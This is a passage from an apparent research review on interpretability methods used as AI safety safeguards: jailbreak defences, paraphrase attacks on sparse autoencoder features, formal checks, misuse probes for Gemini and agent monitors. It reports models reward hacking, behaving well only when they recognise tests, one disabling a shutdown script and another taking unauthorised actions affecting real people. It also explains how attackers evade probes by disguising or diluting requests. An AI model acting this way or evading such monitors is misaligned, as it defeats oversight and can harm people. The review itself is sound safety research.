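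Coalson and Hong made the test more demanding by optimising the prompts for three of the six attacks against each defended model, so these attacks could adapt to the defence. But one attack that disguises the wording of a request still succeeded in 21.5% of cases against the defended Gemma2-9B, while latent adversarial training stopped it completely.

Chen and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested four older defences against seven kinds of attack. All four disturb a model's activations during training, and two use the refusal direction. The defences greatly reduced the harm from most attacks, but barely helped against one that hides the request in a programming task. Chen and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety in training, because each defence trains on one kind of perturbation at a time.

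Their own method searches for a set of perturbations that change the model's later activations in different ways. It maximises the *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix whose columns are the average changes. Two identical changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two at right angles have a norm of 2, so the search favours changes that are varied as well as large. In a comparison on one model, training on the 64 most varied perturbations worked as well as training on all 512.

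The table shows how harmful the answers to the code-based attack were on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often each model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Harm: original | Harm: older defences | Harm: new method | Wrong refusals: original | Wrong refusals: older defences | Wrong refusals: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 18.9–20.2 | 6.3 | 5.6% | 15.4–21.5% | 12.5% |
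| Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 18.7–19.2 | 8.3 | 10.0% | 27.4–38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 21.4–22.8 | 8.9 | 1.2% | 3.3–4.7% | 4.2% |

The older defences protected against some changes much better than others, as do adversarially trained image classifiers, which do badly on foggy photos. The defences substantially reduced the harm from requests in other languages, but not from requests hidden in code. The two that use the refusal direction did no better against the code-based attack than the other two. Chen and colleagues' method worked better, but it roughly doubled wrongful refusals in Qwen and Llama and more than tripled them in Mistral.

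Yin and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and built a detector that reads the activity of many heads along the refusal direction before the model answers. On a large benchmark of attacks, the detector had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.27 for Gemma-2-2B's own refusals. F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. However, on harmless prompts chosen because safety systems often refuse them, the detector for Llama-3-8B raised a false alarm 58% of the time. Llama itself wrongly refused 67% of these prompts, but 58% is still too high for a detector that blocks whatever it flags. An attacker who knows about a detector may also be able to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* describes breaking an earlier defence of this kind and then rebuilding it.

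Explanations of refusal have therefore helped improve defences, especially by reducing how many harmless requests a defended model refuses. They have not yet produced a defence that reliably withstands new kinds of attack, and every trained defence in these comparisons increased wrongful refusals on average. The tests also used small open models, so it is unclear how well the same methods would protect the most capable models.

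## Adversarial tests and formal checks of interpretations

Yin and colleagues' jailbreak detector bases a safety decision on an interpretation of the model's activations. In a simpler version, a developer could block a request whenever a sparse autoencoder activates a feature for growing pathogens. This works only if the feature responds to what the request asks for. If replacing "someone" with "somebody" switches the feature off, the developer blocks one request and allows another that means the same. Good results on ordinary prompts don't rule out this failure, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. An interpretation used as a safeguard must therefore hold even when an attacker rewords a request without changing its meaning. Attackers can also evade monitors that use a model's activations without an autoencoder.

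An interpretation has to be faithful as well as stable. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that an autoencoder would be perfectly stable if it always activated the same harmless features, even if the model were unsafe. Not every feature should be stable, either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that some features may represent a particular word or grammatical form, and such a feature should change with the wording.

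### How much features change with the wording

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single token of a prompt to alter a sparse autoencoder's active features as much as possible. In Gemma 2 9B, the altered prompts shared only about 20–30% of their strongest features with the originals. When the researchers tried to switch off particular features, they succeeded about 90% of the time.

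An adversarially chosen token may also change the prompt's meaning, so Li and colleagues ran a milder test in which a language model replaced one word with a synonym. Across five combinations of model and autoencoder, the altered prompts kept 66–73% of the strongest features, and none of the five most active features switched off. A safeguard that monitors a few very active features may therefore withstand ordinary rewording better than one that compares whole sets of features, though both remain vulnerable to adversaries.

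Ladner and Althoff tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders across five model families. They call these *interpretable replacement networks* because people read features from them instead of from the model's own neurons. In each test sentence, they picked a word with many dictionary meanings and reworded the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the earlier content words with synonyms, or having a language model rewrite the sentence.

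They then compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after the change. Their measure was the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 that share 10 features contain 30 different features, so their index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over all layers:

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All earlier content words | Rewritten sentence |
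|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
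| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of GPT-2's 20 strongest features remained, and 0.13 means that fewer than five did. In one example, Gemma 2 2B processed a request about culturing a laboratory sample. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology, and none of those four remained in the top eight after the attack.

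Ladner and Althoff computed these figures by taking the smallest box that contained the activations for every paraphrase and searching it for the point with the least overlap. If one paraphrase gives two neurons the activations (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which may not correspond to any sentence. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so much of the box may consist of activations that no sentence produces, and real paraphrases may preserve more features than the table suggests. The synonym test by Li's team used real sentences and still changed about 30% of the strongest features, so the effect is probably not just a result of using the box.

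### A bound on the error of a replacement network

To check faithfulness, Ladner and Althoff looked for a number δ that the replacement network's error never exceeds anywhere in the box ℋ. For an autoencoder, the condition is

$$\lVert h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\rVert_\infty\le\delta\qquad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal{H}$$

where h is a point in the box and SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. For a transcoder, the error is the difference between its output and that of the MLP it imitates. Suppose that a single activation can lie anywhere between 1 and 3 and that the autoencoder always reconstructs it 10% too low. The error then ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, and the smallest valid δ is 0.3.

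A box with 768 dimensions has too many points to test individually, so the verification program passes the whole box through the calculation at once. Wherever the network bends the box into a complicated shape, the program encloses that shape in a simpler, slightly larger one. If the final set of errors lies between −δ and δ, the bound holds for every point. The enclosures make the bound larger than necessary, so the researchers also used PGD to find the largest error they could. The true maximum lies between that error and the bound. In GPT-2, both rose in later layers, so loose enclosures don't fully explain the growing error there.

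Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the verified bound by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features per input from 74 to 14, although reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse.

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the bound is still loose. Its median after retraining was about 50 per activation, while a typical box extended no more than 0.69 from its centre in any dimension. Retraining also loosened the bound for very small changes. The median rose from 11 to 30 for boxes that extended only 0.01 in each dimension, but fell from 320 to 95 for boxes that extended 0.1.

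Retraining helped even less with the features people would read. Only two or three of the 20 strongest could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The proof calculates the lowest and highest score each feature can reach. A feature is proved to stay only if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest score. Few features meet this condition because the dictionary has more than 24,000 of them.

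The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose that only the top two of four features count, with these possible scores:

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3.5 |

Only B can reach A's lowest score, so A is certain to stay. All three others can reach B's lowest score, so the proof doesn't guarantee that B stays. But if C and D score highly only when B does too, B might never drop out. The two or three features are therefore only a guaranteed minimum. The retrained autoencoder activates only 14 features on average, so its top 20 must often include inactive ones, whose order matters little to a reader.

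### Is the autoencoder fragile, or the model?

An interpretation can change and still be accurate if the model's behavior also changed. GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. Ladner and Althoff argue that it is reasonable to attribute the remaining instability to the model, since the retrained autoencoder follows the model more closely.

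The 21% is only weak evidence for this. If a model assigns almost equal probability to "big" and "large" as the next word, a tiny change can reverse their ranking without altering anything important. Some automatically generated synonyms may also not fit the sentence, in which case a different prediction would be correct. A model can also predict the same token through different internal computations. It would help to compare feature overlap for paraphrases that hardly change the model's output probabilities with that for paraphrases that change them a lot.

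In the same table, the overlap in GPT-2 at the mildest level was 0.37 for the autoencoders and 0.79 for the transcoders, although both describe the same model processing the same kind of sentences. The two tools reconstruct different parts of the computation, so they need not be equally stable, but a difference this large suggests that the instability depends on the choice of tool as well as on the model.

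Li and colleagues tested the model more directly by training probes on its activations to recognise broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a headline was about business. After the attacks on the autoencoder's features, the probes' miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, so the model still represented these properties while its autoencoder features changed. But this is an easy test because the properties are so broad. A prompt can remain harmful while the harm it describes changes, and an autoencoder with separate features for different harms should then respond differently. The researchers say their results are not a verdict against autoencoders and suggest looking for ways to separate reliable features from unreliable ones.

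Huang and colleagues found that an autoencoder can itself cause instability when it keeps only the k highest-scoring features. A feature just above the cutoff can drop out because another feature's score rises slightly, even if the evidence for the first feature has hardly changed. In GPT-2, features closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

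When Huang's team raised k, the number of features kept, from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Changing the dictionary size shifted that chance by only about two percentage points. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a low reconstruction error, which Gorton and Lewis used as a sign of less superposition, does not mean that individual features are dependable.

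Huang and colleagues also trained autoencoders to keep a sentence's features ranked above those that might displace them in a paraphrase. This raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points without changing the language model. Reconstruction stayed close to its earlier level, which makes it less likely that the training produced stability by hiding real changes in the model. At least part of the instability therefore came from the autoencoder.

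Random starting weights have a similar effect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds can learn different features but still cover the same regions of activation space. A feature that one autoencoder finds and another doesn't may be one of several ways to divide up the same information.

Some changes that look like faults in the autoencoder may reflect how the model represents words in context. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) added adjectives to nouns and compared the features active at the noun. The active sets changed much more than people's judgements of the concepts would, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and "yellow" might be expected only to add features. In a separate test, the overlap between the feature sets of different words followed the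 similarity of the model's own activations more closely than it followed human judgements.

The autoencoder and the model's representations are probably both fragile, and these studies don't establish how much each contributes. The developer's safeguard for blocking requests fails either way, but the remedy differs. If the autoencoder causes the failure, a better one can help. If the model represents two equivalent requests differently, a faithful autoencoder should show that difference, and the developer has to make the model more robust or use a safeguard that doesn't depend on that representation.

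### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits can also change with the examples used to identify them. *Certified Circuits* addresses this by repeating the search on 1,000 subsets made by deleting examples at random. A neuron or connection enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it in nearly all the subsets.

The guarantee is that the circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples in the original set, where

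$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, τ is the share of searches that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. The default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one photo. It holds with 99.9% confidence. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion. The largest reported r is 59, which requires p = 0.99 with τ still at 0.95, so each search uses only about one example in a hundred.

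Certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet photos, they reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the network's channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% accuracy with 70% of the channels. The whole network was 78% accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photos, the whole network's accuracy was 7% and the certified circuits' was 94%.

These accuracies are not evidence that the circuits explain the model. The test of a crocodile circuit uses only crocodile photos, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the circuits fail to reproduce most of the network's mistakes, a problem that Zhang and colleagues' circuits for language models also had. A certified circuit for digital watches left out neurons that mostly responded to hands and wrists. If the network uses wrists to recognize watches, the circuit leaves out part of what the network does.

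The guarantee also doesn't cover attacked photos, because it concerns the examples used to find the circuit, not the inputs people later apply it to. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses those inputs by proving that a circuit agrees with the model on every input in a continuous region. It can also prove that the two still agree when activations outside the circuit vary within set limits. Neither method provides both guarantees, and the proofs in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* have so far been limited to small image classifiers because they depend on exact verification programs.

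### Plausible explanations of random networks

An explanation can be stable and still describe nothing that the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photos, because the analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for false positives.

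Interpretability methods can produce similar results on trained networks and on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers. In its own demonstration, probes trained on a randomised version of BERT, an older language model, predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. The probes can do this because information about the words survives the random layers, so they can learn that a word like "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

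The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and count how many give a result at least as good as the real one:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

If four of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The test doesn't require retraining the model, and 20 random copies can be enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

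For the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, but the probes give no evidence that training put it there. In a third test, on the locations of places, probes on the last layers of a small language model did better than probes on copies that kept the model's embeddings but had random later layers.

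Passing this test does not show that an explanation is correct, because several explanations can fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, as does one containing only B, and neither circuit can be made smaller. A discovery method that always selected A would also pass a test of stability.

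Interventions can show which circuit is correct. When X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the real network's output to 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. This matters for safeguards because a developer who blocked A alone would not have stopped the behaviour. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal such alternatives.

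### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested explanations by building proofs on them. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running the model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves an average accuracy of 99.92%, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and that number grows rapidly with longer inputs.

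The researchers worked out from the weights how the models solve the task. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The order of the inputs hardly matters. The researchers proved that, for a network with this structure, checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough, and they could assume the worst case for the effects of order. The resulting proof took about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than checking every input, and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that used the whole explanation took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed at most about 70% accuracy.

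The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is incomplete. Researchers running an ordinary ablation might replace the unexplained parts with their average values, but in a proof they have to assume that those parts do as much damage as possible, so leaving out something important weakens the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the model's attention matched the simple description more closely, though the clearest of these trends accounted for only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, where a tight bound suggests that the explanation is accurate and a short proof suggests that it is simple.

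This is a much stricter test than reproducing a model's average behaviour on selected prompts, because the proof accounts for every possible input. However, it guarantees only average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker could choose any of them. Ruling out adversarial examples would require a proof about each input, or about every input an attacker can reach.

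Formal checks are hard to extend to larger models mainly because worst-case errors multiply. If each of 40 steps could enlarge an error by 10%, the worst case is about 45 times the original error, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues met this problem within a single layer when they simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. Ladner and Althoff verify each layer separately because the enclosures become too large when they follow a set of inputs through many layers. They have not yet joined the results into a guarantee for a whole language model.

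## Use of interpretability in laboratories' safety work

AI developers cannot wait for formal guarantees that cover their largest models, because they already need to know whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, or whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once aimed mainly to explain completely how networks compute. Both teams have since turned to work that could help with such problems sooner, and much of it uses simpler methods than circuits or sparse autoencoders.

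### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Under the new approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future, more general AI and measure their progress on a related task with today's models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

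The team was disappointed with the results of the more ambitious work, both its own and others'. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate when researchers switch off a part, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. A model's use of tools over many steps is also much harder to analyse than a single next-word prediction. However, researchers can now study behaviour that earlier models did not show, such as cheating on tasks and recognising tests. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work, but they consider it one of several approaches worth trying.

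Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have taken unauthorised actions, and investigators want to know what led to them.

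According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to serve as a main defence.

The two teams still work differently. Lindsey's team usually explores a puzzling behaviour freely and uses an objective task mainly as a final check, whereas Nanda and colleagues advise most researchers to look for such a task within about two weeks. They worry that researchers can easily fool themselves without one, and their main example is their own experience with sparse autoencoders.

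### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Google DeepMind's researchers had predicted that an interpretable classifier would also be more robust. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, so it should do better on unfamiliar data. Checking this prediction directly tests the proposed link between interpretability and robustness.

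In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of probe for detecting prompts with harmful intent, using Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. A sparse probe computes a weighted sum of only a few features of a sparse autoencoder, from one to about 50.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and used another 1,014 for validation. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts, which stayed harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. They gave others an instruction that made the request innocuous, such as to count the words in the text. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that did not appear in training. A probe that had only learned to spot dangerous words or a particular jailbreak would therefore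 do badly.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single autoencoder feature did worse. Probes with five or more features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than it did on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap.

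The autoencoders helped improve the linear probe's training data. While inspecting their features, Smith and colleagues noticed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. They removed these differences before the comparison; otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them. The researchers think they could have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

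*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions. It found that simple methods were about as good as autoencoders at exposing accidental patterns and poor data. Autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no way to combine the two that consistently beat combinations of ordinary probes alone. In a later account of the work, they wrote that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

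Autoencoders may do badly because they miss the relevant features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Gemma also may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case even an ideal autoencoder would have no single feature for it.

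In a discussion of the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not how well autoencoders decompose a model's activations. Relying on fewer concepts might not improve generalisation even with a perfect autoencoder. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and exclude those that should not matter. Marks and colleagues had earlier used this approach to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's occupations from their biographies, without needing labelled data that separated gender from occupation. But he conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

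The result is therefore evidence that interpretable parts alone do not make a classifier more robust. It leaves open whether a person who understands those parts could make the classifier more robust.

### Probes that detect misuse

Google DeepMind now uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini, its commercial language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes these probes, which are designed to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model might double the cost of running the system. A probe adds very little to the cost because Gemini already computes the activations that the probe uses.

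The main difficulty was long prompts. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose that each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and each ordinary token scores −1. On its own, the request averages 10. If the user puts it in front of enough code to make the whole prompt 900,000 tokens long, the average falls to almost exactly −1, and the probe lets the prompt through.

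Kramár and colleagues therefore looked at short stretches of the prompt separately. The two scores are

$$f_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j,\qquad f_{\text{window}}=\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

where x_j stands for the activations at token j, w for the weights of the simple probe, v_j for the new probe's score at that token and α_j for how much attention it gives the token. The new probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute a harmful passage.

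Taking the highest score creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt gives ordinary text more chances to score high by accident. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to do the same classification. For the disguised attacks, another Gemini model rewrote each request as a natural part of a story.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
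|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| The same, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

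The probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens missed very few attacks, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, making it useless in practice. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed a moving average for long prompts. In the Gemini tests, the moving average missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the window probe for their further experiments.

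The paper combines the error rates into one score in which wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, while the window probe had an error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. The paper also describes its best probes as better than the language models, but these scores only support calling them comparable.

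Mistaken flags matter this much because attacks are rare. If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million prompts would contain 100 attacks. The window probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe's result only in clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. One such combination did slightly better than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

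The probes remain weak against attackers who adapt. The window probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, but it missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, about twice as many as Flash. The disguises were single rewrites made without feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. As with KataGo's defences, good results against known attacks did not carry over to new ones.

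It is also debatable whether these probes are an achievement of mechanistic interpretability. Marks does not count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it found. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a probe needs an intervention to count as mechanistic. The Gemini probes show that a model's activations are useful for safety, but building the probes did not require understanding how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

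### Monitoring agents

Developers also monitor their own models for unwanted behaviour, especially when a model works as an agent, taking many actions without supervision. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a language model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally people. This resembles Google DeepMind's arrangement, in which a probe that uses little compute reduces the work left for methods that use more.

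Such monitors can target *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task by taking a shortcut its developers did not want, such as copying an answer from memory instead of solving the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open-source models and three tests of agents. The researchers estimated a direction for reward hacking by comparing the models' average activations on simple, artificial code examples. Their probes detected cases that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

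The Goodfire team also tried to find out what the direction represents. They searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly and found, for example, one about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. A direction that only tracked a quirk of the code examples would be unlikely to activate on this passage. This makes the probe easier to trust than an unexplained classifier, though only an intervention could show that the direction affects whether the model cheats.

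Other kinds of misbehaviour are so rare that there may be very few examples to train a probe on. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that a few examples can be enough if there are plenty of examples of normal behaviour. But one of its tests was spam detection, which is easy for a modern language model, and the experiments used only one layer of each model. When the researchers used a language model to write more spam examples, some were very similar to one another. Examples of deception written by a deceptive model would be even harder to check.

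The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one example, so Anthropic and OpenAI are investing in monitors that use activations. These monitors also need adversarial testing, since Kramár's probes failed on rewritten requests and sparse autoencoder features can change under a paraphrase.

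### Audits before release

Pre-release tests of a model are misleading if the model recognises them. Nanda and colleagues report that this happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to estimate a direction for this *evaluation awareness*. When they subtracted the direction from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

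This is one of the clearest practical uses of interpretability, because an ordinary test would have falsely reassured developers. However, changing activations can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to verify that lower awareness caused a change in behaviour. If subtracting random directions of the same size also produced misaligned behaviour, some of the 8% might come from the disturbance itself. The result also did not depend on a detailed explanation of the model, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the one from a pair of prompts.

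A direction in a model's activations that works well for monitoring a property may not work for correcting the model's behaviour through steering. In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, another researcher reported that linear probes classified well but often relied on accidental patterns, and that steering with their directions did not work. The difference between the average activations of two groups of examples worked well for both classification and steering.

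Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* use two models, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training both to reduce the reconstruction error also makes the explanations more informative. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped trace unexpected answers in Russian to badly formatted training data.

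It also found signs of evaluation awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The tool gave the same signal in 4% of ordinary conversations, so a score just above 5% is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence is that the signal changed as predicted when researchers steered the model's awareness or made the tests more realistic.

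Anthropic has also given such tools to automated auditors, AI agents that look for flaws in another model. On one benchmark, agents with natural language autoencoders identified the cause of a planted flaw without seeing the model's training data. Marks said that in an earlier, similar exercise, in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective, ordinary semantic search through the training data was a good alternative to autoencoders. Much of the apparent benefit of interpretability therefore disappears when auditors can search the training data, though auditors without that access may still need interpretability tools.

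Auditors sometimes need no access to a model's internals. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction to put first. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This method works only while written reasoning is informative, and Lindsey expects such reasoning to become less informative.

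### An investigation after an incident

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a case where the written record was hard to interpret. In AISI's tests of cybersecurity skills, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) carried out its own investigation and found that no real-world harm resulted.

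*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned in the transcripts that the people involved were simulated, which seems to explain its actions. But its justifications for this conclusion were invalid, and in simulated replays it frequently took the same kind of action in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

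The replays therefore showed that the stated reason was unreliable, but not what role it played. The model may have believed, on poor grounds, that the people were simulated, or it may have made the claim to justify something it was going to do anyway. The two possibilities look the same in a transcript but could differ inside the model, for instance in whether it represents the people as real while writing that they are not. Lindsey lists this incident among those in which the interpretability team invested heavily, because such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking".

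Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating unwanted behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. Developers can follow this advice without first determining what the model believed.

According to the technology news site XenoSpectrum (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better in the same scenario because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. The method used on Sonnet 4.5 could help researchers find out. If suppressing the newer models' evaluation awareness made them misbehave more, and random changes of the same size did not, better training could not be the whole explanation.

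### The case for complete explanations

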